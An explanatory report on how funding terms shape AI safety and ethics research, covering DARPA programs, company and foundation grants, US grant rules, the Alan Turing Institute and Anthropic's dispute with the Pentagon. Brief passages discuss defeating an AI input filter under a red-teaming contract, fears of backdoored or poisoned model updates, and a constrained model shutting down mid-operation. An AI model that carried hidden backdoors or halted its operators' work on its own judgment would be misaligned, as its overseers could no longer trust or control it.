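A newer program shows how much the "fundamental research" label matters. DARPA's *CLARA* describes a fundamental research program that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that derives conclusions by logical rules. The program aims to build AI whose behavior engineers can vouch for with more confidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that participants have to produce open-source software. In answers to applicants' questions, DARPA (2026) said that the focus was on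 open intellectual property and that it did not expect to supply any models. Within about a year, DARPA offered one program on dependable AI that researchers can't publish from without permission and another that requires them to make their software open source. Ranking "military funding" as a single category hides this difference in terms.

The promise about citizenship has weakened somewhat. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, reviews proposals for fundamental research for foreign influence. It updated its criteria in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. It has also told certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations, end the problematic ones and report back by August 31, 2026, to stay eligible for federal research money. Researchers on open programs may still publish what they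 like, but they have less choice of collaborators.

### Company gifts and sponsored research

One of the two main ways companies pay for university research is the unrestricted gift. The company gives money to the university, often to support a named researcher or a broad topic, and gets no contractual rights in return. It can't demand results by a certain date, read the paper before publication or own the findings. Technology companies often use these gifts for small research awards.

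A sponsored research contract sets out a statement of work, a budget, a schedule and who owns the results. A company sponsor can usually review a draft for one to three months before the researcher submits it, so that it can apply for patents and remove its confidential information. Universities generally resist clauses that would let a sponsor suppress the conclusions. A company that commissions a product may own it outright, as OpenAI does with questions it paid for in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

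The written terms of a gift are much safer for independence, but *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) explains why they may not be enough. Universities judge their staff partly on the money they bring in, and an award from a famous company also brings prestige. A company can therefore help the career of a researcher whose work suits it without asking for anything. Sometimes a department adds its own money to turn a small company grant into a full PhD scholarship, so the university also pays for research on the company's topic. Many of these students will later want internships or jobs at the same companies.

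Kirkham also argues that researchers who depend on a company's data or systems may hold back because the company could withdraw access. He proposes that companies fund organizations instead of named individuals, and let independent reviewers choose projects without knowing who applied. He also proposes that universities stop counting company money as a sign of good performance.

Kirkham reasons from incentives and doesn't measure how often they change a paper. Much of his argument also applies to other funders, since universities also want DARPA contracts and foundation grants. Companies differ from these funders because they may also be the subject of the research. An academic who studies a company's model may need the company's money, its permission to use the model and its goodwill toward her students.

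### Foundation grants

Berger and Oehlsen write that Coefficient Giving gave grantees a lot of flexibility in its early years because nobody was sure what would work. It now has firmer views and concentrates on worst-case risks. Its $40 million call for technical proposals lists the areas it finds promising. A researcher who wants to study everyday harms, such as unfair hiring software, is less likely to fit these priorities. Applicants propose their own projects within the favored areas, so they have more freedom to define the problem than they would under DARPA's SABER program.

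The essay's best evidence that the organization tolerates criticism is a contest it held for essays that might change its views on AI risk. The top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged the organization's thinking at the time. This is a good sign, but welcoming criticism in a contest is easier than renewing a grant for someone who keeps finding that the funder's strategy is wrong. Berger and Oehlsen set out a policy rather than contract terms, so the organization can change it without a grantee's consent.

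The table compares these arrangements. The two company columns describe the usual agreements at American universities, but individual ones vary. "By agreement" in the last column marks points that Berger and Oehlsen's essay doesn't cover.

| | SABER contract | DARPA fundamental research (CLARA) | Company gift | Company-sponsored research | Coefficient Giving grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the problem | DARPA, including the score | DARPA sets the goal, researchers propose the method | Researcher, sometimes within a theme | Both sides, in a statement of work | Researcher, within favored areas |
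| Deliverables | Attack tools or a toolkit, for use in experiments over 24 months | Open-source software | None | Reports and results by agreed dates | By agreement |
| Who can hold back a paper | DARPA | Nobody, if the work is unclassified | Nobody | Company can usually delay it and remove confidential details | By agreement |
| Who owns the results | Usually the contractor, with a government license | Same, with open release of software | University or researcher | Negotiated | By agreement |
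| Who may work on it | US organizations, with cleared US citizens for secret work | No citizenship rule, but a security review | University decides | University decides, sometimes with company staff | By agreement |
| How the money can stop | DARPA declines the next phase or ends the contract | DARPA declines the next phase or ends the award | Company gives no further gift | Company ends or doesn't renew the contract | Funder doesn't renew; earlier termination by agreement |

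### A safeguard that fails

A computer scientist at an American university might test a safeguard that her funder likes, a filter meant to catch manipulated inputs before they reach an AI system. She might find that a simple trick gets past it in 90 of 100 attempts.

If a researcher working under DARPA's SABER program defeats a filter that protects a military drone, she has done what the agency hired her to do. Her attack raises the score, so DARPA has good reason to keep paying her. But she can't publish the result, present it at a conference or post it on her website without written approval. Officials could easily justify a refusal, because a 90 percent failure rate is a performance characteristic of a military system. They might be right to refuse, since an enemy could copy the attack, but engineers who use a similar filter in a civilian product may then never hear that it fails. Her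 position would be worse if she had been hired to build the filter, because she would be reporting that she had missed her target.

In a fundamental research program like CLARA, a researcher could publish a paper about a failed safeguard without showing it to anyone at DARPA. She would still need approval for a press release, since DARPA doesn't count publicity as a result of research. That gives officials some influence over how many people hear about the failure. They would also decide whether to fund the next phase of her work, and the failure could count for or against her depending on what she had promised.

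With a company gift, she can publish everything, including the method, and the company has no right to take its money back. But the company may sell the filter, and it can fund someone else next year without giving a reason. If it does, neither she nor anyone else will know whether the paper was the cause. She may also have trouble doing the study, because a gift doesn't include access to a filter that runs inside the company's own systems.

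Sponsored research might give her that access, but the company would see the draft first and have time to fix the filter or prepare a public response. It could also remove details that the contract treats as confidential. If those details include how the filter works, other researchers may be unable to check her published claim. Redaction rights create a similar problem for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

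Coefficient Giving doesn't sell filters, and nothing in its stated approach would discourage her from publishing, but it does have an intellectual stake. If it has backed this kind of safeguard for years, her paper suggests that its staff chose badly and may embarrass other grantees. A funder that wants to prevent disasters should welcome the news, and the contest prize suggests that Coefficient Giving sometimes does. But she would still be asking the same people to renew her grant. If they refused, she would have few places to go, because most of the field's philanthropic money comes from this one donor.

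SABER's written terms are clearly the worst of these for publication. But a researcher would probably feel the least pressure to soften her finding under SABER, because DARPA wanted the safeguard to break. Under a company gift, she could publish freely but would have a financial reason to find that the filter works.

### US grants since 2025

Government research funding in the United States was already becoming less arm's-length before 2025, and has become much less so since. This weakens a common argument for trusting government money more than company money, which is that officials set broad aims, outside scientists judge the proposals, and a researcher who follows the rules keeps her grant until it ends.

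Under federal guidance from 2013, an agency acting alone could end a grant only if the recipient broke its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026). Revisions in 2020 and 2024, one under each party, also let agencies end a grant that no longer served their goals or priorities. The National Science Foundation has included such a clause in its general grant conditions since at least November 2020, but the power did not attract much notice for several years.

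An executive order that President Trump signed on August 7, 2025 requires a senior political appointee at each agency to review grants twice, when the agency announces the funding and when it makes the award (Government Executive, 2025). The order also requires agencies to revise existing discretionary grants to permit "immediate termination for convenience", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Procurement contracts had long given the government this right. A convenience clause lets an agency end a grant without showing that the researcher did anything wrong, or even that the agency's priorities have changed.

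The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in *Updated Terms and Conditions of Award* (2025) that every new award from October 1, 2025 would carry the clause on agency priorities. NASA went further in January 2026 and gave itself the right to end grants for convenience, according to the University of Maine's *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)*. In 2025, NIH and the National Science Foundation cancelled large numbers of grants because their subjects no longer fit agency priorities, although courts reversed some of the cancellations.

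In May 2026 the White House budget office, OMB, and 41 agencies proposed a rule to make the changes uniform. Appointees would use their own judgment on proposals and not defer to peer review. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, the rule would also require every discretionary grant to allow termination for convenience. Senate Democrats objected that OMB has no authority to do this and that the rule would weaken Congress's control over spending.

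Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026. In early December, none of the proposed funding bills would have extended the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Despite the block, several agencies have already begun to put parts of the proposal into their own policies and award terms, Ngun (2026) reports in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*. However, the National Science Foundation removed the provisions that rested only on the proposal after receiving thousands of comments, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*. All three sources come from groups that oppose the rule.

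The changes seriously weaken the arm's-length argument for American grants. Peer reviewers still read proposals, but an appointee can block funding for projects they recommend, and an agency can more easily end a project halfway through. An AI safety researcher whose findings annoyed an administration would have good reason to worry about both. The argument was never strong for a contract like SABER, where the agency chooses the problem and can already end the work.

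The changes affect only a small part of the government money in this field so far, because most of the civil government funding on record is British and not subject to American grant rules. But for researchers with American grants, the old ranking of funders may now be reversed in one respect. A federal agency with a convenience clause can stop paying in the middle of a project, while a company that regrets an unrestricted gift can only refuse to give another.

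## Defense pressure on the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic

Governments can push AI researchers toward military aims without giving them a defense grant. In 2025 a British minister did this to the Alan Turing Institute, whose core funding came from a civil research council. In 2026 the Pentagon pressured Anthropic, which was selling it software.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, a charity, is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. In 2024 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a civil funding body, awarded it £100 million over five years. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, asking it to put defense and national security first. Kyle also wanted new leadership suited to that priority, and he warned that the government might review the institute's longer-term funding in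 2026.

Kyle argued that AI capabilities were critical to Britain's security. The institute was also in a weak position to resist. According to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), it had faced heavy criticism in recent years, and some critics wanted it wound down.

By August 2025 the institute was closing projects on online safety, housing and health inequality. It had told about 50 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, that they might lose their jobs. Staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute could collapse because of the threat to its funding. They also accused its leaders of misusing public money and running a toxic workplace. In September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down.

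Some of the institute's troubles predated Kyle's letter. It was already restructuring, and in December 2024 more than 90 staff had signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. So the complaint to the regulator was about managers as well as military work.

Among these closures, the online safety work was closest to AI safety, though the two fields only partly overlap. Closing a project can restrict research without censorship. The researchers could still publish their findings, but they lost the means to do the next study. This is a strong form of agenda-setting because the minister applied it to an institute early in a five-year grant.

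In November 2026 Times Higher Education reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money for the taxpayer. An elected government can fairly ask this of a national institute, and may also reasonably want more defense research. But value for money doesn't measure whether the remaining staff can choose questions that the security services don't care about. Anyone who sorted the institute's papers by funder would still count the core grant as civil money.

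### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which American defense and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into use across the department. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

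Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

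In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company's training and testing showed Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also argued on moral grounds that dropping the limits would defeat its founders' purpose in starting the company.

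Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he would perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits.

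Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including non-military business. Congress had created the power behind the label in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the move against Anthropic as unprecedented.

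### The government's reasons

The government's basic argument, made by Trump and Hegseth, was that the military answers to an elected president and that unelected executives shouldn't hold a veto over its operations. The Pentagon asked only for uses that the law already allowed. On this view, Congress and the courts should set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a software supplier should not add its own.

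Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2:

- AI models are easy to manipulate, and Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation.
- The Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" that a hostile company controlled and that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.
- Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December, its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.
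- Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active operations, even though its existing terms clearly allowed that use. An unnamed executive had made the comment to a software vendor.
- The company had used the negotiations for public relations and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that commanders face real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses.

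Some of these reasons held up badly. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it couldn't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then stopped emphasizing a mid-operation shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Amodei had also confirmed that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here," which would be odd if he suspected the company of sabotage.

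The worry about a poisoned update is harder to dismiss because, although the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, researchers don't yet know how to prove that a large model has no hidden behavior. Many AI safety researchers work on this problem. But the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case therefore depended on distrust of Anthropic, which it attributed partly to what the company had told the press.

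### Two courts that disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and on August 27 ruled against the government on most points. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied the company a fair process and applied the 2010 power more broadly than the law allowed. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

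The other case concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security and went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI purchases during an active conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes this reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that unpredictable AI and a vendor the government didn't trust might be enough to justify the designation.

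Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority that ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. According to Reuters, they thought it reasonable to fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. They also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's blacklisting stands under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban, the order to military contractors and the designation under the older law. The administration isn't united on the blacklist. Curi (2026)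 reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a top Pentagon official reaffirmed it in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The threat to researchers' independence depends largely on whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term or for criticizing the Pentagon in public. Customers often drop suppliers over their terms, but a government that tries to stop other customers from buying from a critic is a much bigger threat to anyone with an unwelcome finding.

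The appeals judges leaned toward the first reading from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes their April order, which describes Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. The government similarly argued in San Francisco that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences and faced trouble only when he turned down the contract language. Lin answered that the same limits had been in place for two years and no one in government had called them a security risk. Hegseth first raised the label after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

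Both sequences fit the dates. But Michael's memo lists hostility in the press among the reasons for raising the risk level, so by the government's account the criticism played some part. It is much less clear whether Hegseth would have acted without the criticism, and a rehearing could still change the legal outcome.

### What happened to the researchers

Anthropic's managers made nearly all the visible decisions. Amodei wrote the emails, the public essay and the refusal, and Anthropic's head of policy joined him at the meeting with Hegseth. The disputed terms governed what the Pentagon could do with Claude and gave it no say over what Anthropic's researchers studied or published. In that respect, they were milder than DARPA's terms for its battlefield AI program.

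The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described mostly commercial losses. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The clearest interruption to technical work was at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. It told its teams to pause work it had funded that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company stop-work orders. Such a pause could disrupt the project of even a researcher with no view on autonomous weapons, though it would not necessarily lead to job losses.

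Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled them after the designation, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated, that the company "continues to speak freely" and that its valuation had risen. Lin replied that this was because her March injunction had restored the earlier situation.

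Some researchers elsewhere spoke up. Thirty-eight people who worked on AI at major companies told Lin in a brief that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the Washington case, in their personal capacities. This took some courage for the OpenAI employees, whose company had announced its own Pentagon supply deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The briefs are advocacy, but their signatures show that the chill wasn't total.

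Nobody can count the people who stayed silent for fear of the consequences, because outsiders can't tell why an engineer didn't sign the brief. The engineer may have agreed with Hegseth, never heard of the brief, or worried about an employer with a Pentagon contract.

The dispute may have a slower effect on research. Amodei based part of his refusal on what Anthropic had learned from testing Claude. If finding that a model is unreliable can lead to a contract limit, and then to a blacklisting, managers at any supplier have a reason to prefer that nobody runs the test. Publishing research on hidden backdoors is also risky for a company, because a government lawyer can cite it as grounds for distrusting that company. These are guesses based on incentives, like Kirkham's argument about company gifts. The court record is more about sales and speech than about decisions inside laboratories.

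### When AI companies supply the military

When a company sells to the military, its money is partly defense money. The company pays its safety team and makes grants to outside academics from the same general funds that receive the defense revenue, so no one can tell which dollars came from the Pentagon.

An unrestricted gift from OpenAI comes without the publication review or citizenship rules that can accompany a defense grant, whatever OpenAI sells to the Pentagon. But a company that hopes to keep the Pentagon as a large customer has a commercial reason to discourage research that would offend it. The company can do this by ordinary means, such as deciding which teams grow or whose grants it renews, even if the Pentagon doesn't know the research exists.

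The Anthropic case also shows that the government can put more pressure on a company than the size of its defense contract suggests. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In court, Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. The company had an incentive to give a high figure, but Lin noted that the government didn't rebut it. Most of the threat came from Hegseth's order to other companies, which would have forced the many large businesses that sell to the military to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to demand this.

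Hegseth's contract language also affects the rest of the industry. Since January 2026, every company that wants to sell AI services to the Pentagon has had to consider accepting any lawful use. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. Any researchers at those companies who share Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons now know the consequences Anthropic faced for stating them as a condition of sale.

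Anthropic nevertheless had bargaining power that few grantees have, because it had other customers and the government still wanted its products. In April 2026, while the designation was in dispute, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, the company's new model. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A university laboratory that gets most of its income from one defense contract could also refuse a term it found dangerous, but the agency would have little reason to seek its help afterward.

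## Technology company money in university AI ethics research

A technology company was under pressure in the dispute over Claude, but in universities technology companies are usually the funders. Most research on the effects of their money concerns AI ethics, the study of whether AI systems treat people fairly and how they affect society. AI ethics overlaps only partly with AI safety, but nobody seems to have counted company ties in AI safety research separately.

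### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the way technology companies fund universities with the way the tobacco industry did. Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists without tobacco links who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

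The brothers used the literature on tobacco to identify four aims behind the industry's research funding. Tobacco companies wanted to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at the universities they funded, to influence what individual scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics they could use. The brothers then looked for signs of the same aims in the technology industry.

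In 1954 the tobacco companies promised, in a full-page newspaper advertisement, to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also paid for a research council that by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research. Most of the council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, but the funding still helped the companies. At a liability trial in 1990, for example, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla point to the Partnership on AI as a technology counterpart. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others founded it in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now resigned from the partnership, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

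The parallel with tobacco is weaker for university decisions. Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Abdalla and Abdalla report no case of a technology company punishing a university this way. They did find that from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics-related workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organizer with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception was about financial services and featured the heads of AI at big banks.

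Tobacco lawyers refused to fund proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, and they paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The closest example from a technology company comes from leaked documents in which Google told scientists on its own staff to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that companies may screen grants to outside academics in a similar way, but they give no example.

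There is better evidence that technology executives look for sympathetic academics. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. He also cited a Google-funded paper when writing to Congress without disclosing the funding. Choosing whom to fund in this way can produce a selection effect, in which sympathetic researchers are more likely to be funded.

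Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the incentives created by technology company funding can distort research whatever the funder intends. They don't claim that the companies set out to influence academia. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced those companies to release their internal papers, and in 2021 there had been no comparable litigation over technology funding.

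### The faculty survey

To measure how widespread the funding is, Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They classed as working on AI ethics any professor who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

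The table gives the totals. Its percentages leave out professors whose websites had too little information.

| Group | Professors | Ever had a company grant or award | Any tie, including student funding and past jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

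The 97 percent figure, though the most striking, is the least informative because it includes anyone who ever held a company-funded PhD fellowship, did an internship or worked as a consultant. These older ties account for the rise from 19 professors to 32. A summer job fifteen years ago gives a company no obvious influence over a professor with tenure. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that they aren't alleging conscious bias, and that time spent around a company's view of ethics can make that view seem natural. This may be true of some people, but Mohamed Abdalla is a counterexample. The survey's broader measure would count him as financially tied to the industry because he was an intern at Google in 2017, yet he told the New Statesman that his disillusionment with the company began during that internship (Williams, 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*).

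The 58 percent figure for grants and awards is more relevant, but it leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics professors. If none of those 16 had company money, the share would be 39 percent, and if all of them had it, 71 percent. The published figure is probably somewhat high, because one Google award mentioned on a sparse website counts as a "yes", while a sparse website that mentions no award is recorded as "unknown".

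The share is also the same for ethics professors as for AI professors in general, so the survey provides no evidence that companies singled out ethics for funding. They funded AI research, and some of the professors they funded also wrote about ethics, perhaps only once in five years. Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider AI group because they saw that the companies' general interest in AI could explain the result. A professor whose speech recognition work depends on Google may still hesitate to criticize Google in an ethics paper.

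A smaller count covered commentary in *Nature* and *Science*. Of 17 pieces on the social or ethical effects of AI published after 2015, ten (59 percent) had at least one author with a company tie at some point in their career. The sample is small, and a piece with many authors is more likely to include one with a tie.

The main weakness of both counts is that Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the conclusions of people with and without company money, a comparison the Cochrane reviewers did make for drug trials. The faculty survey shows that companies had a way to influence many researchers who write about AI ethics, but not whether they used it.

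### How academics received it

Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that the paper's reception had been "very divisive". Some researchers welcomed the analogy, but academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Well-meaning early readers also told the brothers that peer review would protect the field from any influence. The brothers answered that medicine and public health also had peer review and did not regard it as a solution to tobacco money.

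"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares technology companies' funding of research with tobacco companies' funding, partly because people react badly to tobacco. It reports that readers who first thought about cigarette companies were more willing to take conflicts of interest in computing seriously. The paper explains this choice openly, but a comparison chosen for its emotional force is a poor guide to the size of the problem. The paper concedes that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that the harm from an algorithm is much harder to trace than a death from smoking. Tobacco companies also could not make cigarettes safe, whereas a company that sells hiring software has a commercial reason to want it to be fair, if only to keep its customers out of court.

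Technology researchers are in one respect worse off than epidemiologists, who could study smokers without Philip Morris's permission. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies control much of the information about their products as well as much of the funding. Abdalla and Abdalla likewise say that critical work is nearly impossible unless a company grants access to systems it protects as trade secrets.

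Google has itself treated funding as a reason to doubt a source. In 2017 the advocacy group Campaign for Accountability published a report on academics who had received Google funding. Google responded by pointing out that the group took money from Oracle, a competitor. It is hard to argue that funding discredits Google's critics but has no effect on the professors Google funds.

Universities have refused tobacco money, and Kirkham asks whether they should also refuse money from some technology companies. He would judge a company by whether it fully respects academic freedom, not by whether software is as harmful as cigarettes. Abdalla and Abdalla want researchers to post their full funding histories online and universities to say when they think company money is appropriate. Mohamed Abdalla also proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities. He told Williams that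 he was not optimistic, because whoever gives up the money first is likely to be worse off, and many senior computer scientists are close to the companies.

Abdalla felt that events after the paper's first version, in October 2020, had confirmed it. That month a leaked document showed Google planning to use "academic allies" against European competition rules. In December, Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher, said the company had fired her for resisting its attempts to quash her research. Gebru's case is serious evidence about company employees' freedom, but weaker evidence about professors with a Google grant, because Google can't fire them.

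### Company influence at the FAccT conference

Gebru's disputed paper appeared in 2021 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. That year's sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, along with charities such as the Ford Foundation. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that companies had gained too much influence over the conference. At least nine members of the steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation.

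Their main example is an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants by how closely they resemble an employer's successful workers. A team at Northeastern University examined the software for a paper at the 2021 conference. Pymetrics paid the team, set the criteria for the audit and let the team see the source code. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

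The team tested the software against the four-fifths rule, a standard from American employment law. Under this rule, the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the group that does best. If half of the men pass, for instance, at least 40 percent of the women should. The software met the standard, and Pymetrics later advertised it as "independently audited".

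Young and colleagues object that Pymetrics had excluded other questions, such as whether the four-fifths rule is a good enough definition of fairness. They also think it unlikely that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. That seems plausible, but they can't test it, and they don't show that the result was wrong. The paper disclosed the funding and the limits on its scope, and said that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. However, the reviewers read an anonymous version and may not have known who had paid.

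Their broader claim, that company influence has shut out critical voices, is less convincing. Several large technology companies sponsored FAccT when it published Gebru's paper, and a year later it published this critique of itself. They argue that accepting criticism alongside company research makes the conference look more independent than it is. But if accepting and rejecting critics both count as signs of capture, it is hard to know what evidence would count against the claim. Their evidence that company staff hold many organizing roles is stronger, and Kirkham notes that this matters more in computer science than in other fields because conference papers count as much as journal articles.

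FAccT began to ask for more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, but its members are still divided about industry funding itself. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) reports on a 2025 online poll of 128 people, in which 38 percent wanted the conference to take only the minimum industry funding it needs, 28 percent disagreed and the rest passed. On a proposal to reduce reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, 3 percent were in favor and 72 percent against. With less company money, the conference might also have fewer critics who can afford to come. The participants were volunteers, about 6.5 percent of the members of the conference's main Slack channel, so the exact percentages are not a reliable measure of members' views.

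### How common company ties are

Estimates of how common company ties are depend heavily on what counts as a tie. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counts only company funding that authors acknowledged, in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) instead uses authors' employers, in 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 28 percent of these papers had at least one author from industry, with a peak of 36 percent in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg call each of these cases a conflict of interest but stress that a conflict doesn't imply that the author acted on it.

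The growth seems to have come more from shared authorship than from grants. Hagendorff and Meding found that the share of papers with both academic and company authors rose by 3.6 percentage points a year at three machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019, while the share of purely academic papers fell by 2.9 points a year. The share of purely academic papers that thanked a company showed no clear trend.

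Company-funded papers are more likely to be highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12 percent of those from 2018 to 2022 became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers that listed none. This may be because companies pick researchers who would have done well anyway. Companies are far from the largest source of grants, since public and nonprofit funders supported about half of all the papers in the same years. Gnewuch and Ruas don't separate military agencies from other public funders, so their figures can't show whether defense money was more common than company money.

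Researchers can depend on a company without taking its money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined 100 papers from a leading natural language processing conference in 2022. Of these, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one that someone else had already trained on large amounts of text, and companies had made nearly all such models. The team reported that the papers drew on company models, datasets and earlier results at more than three times the expected rate.

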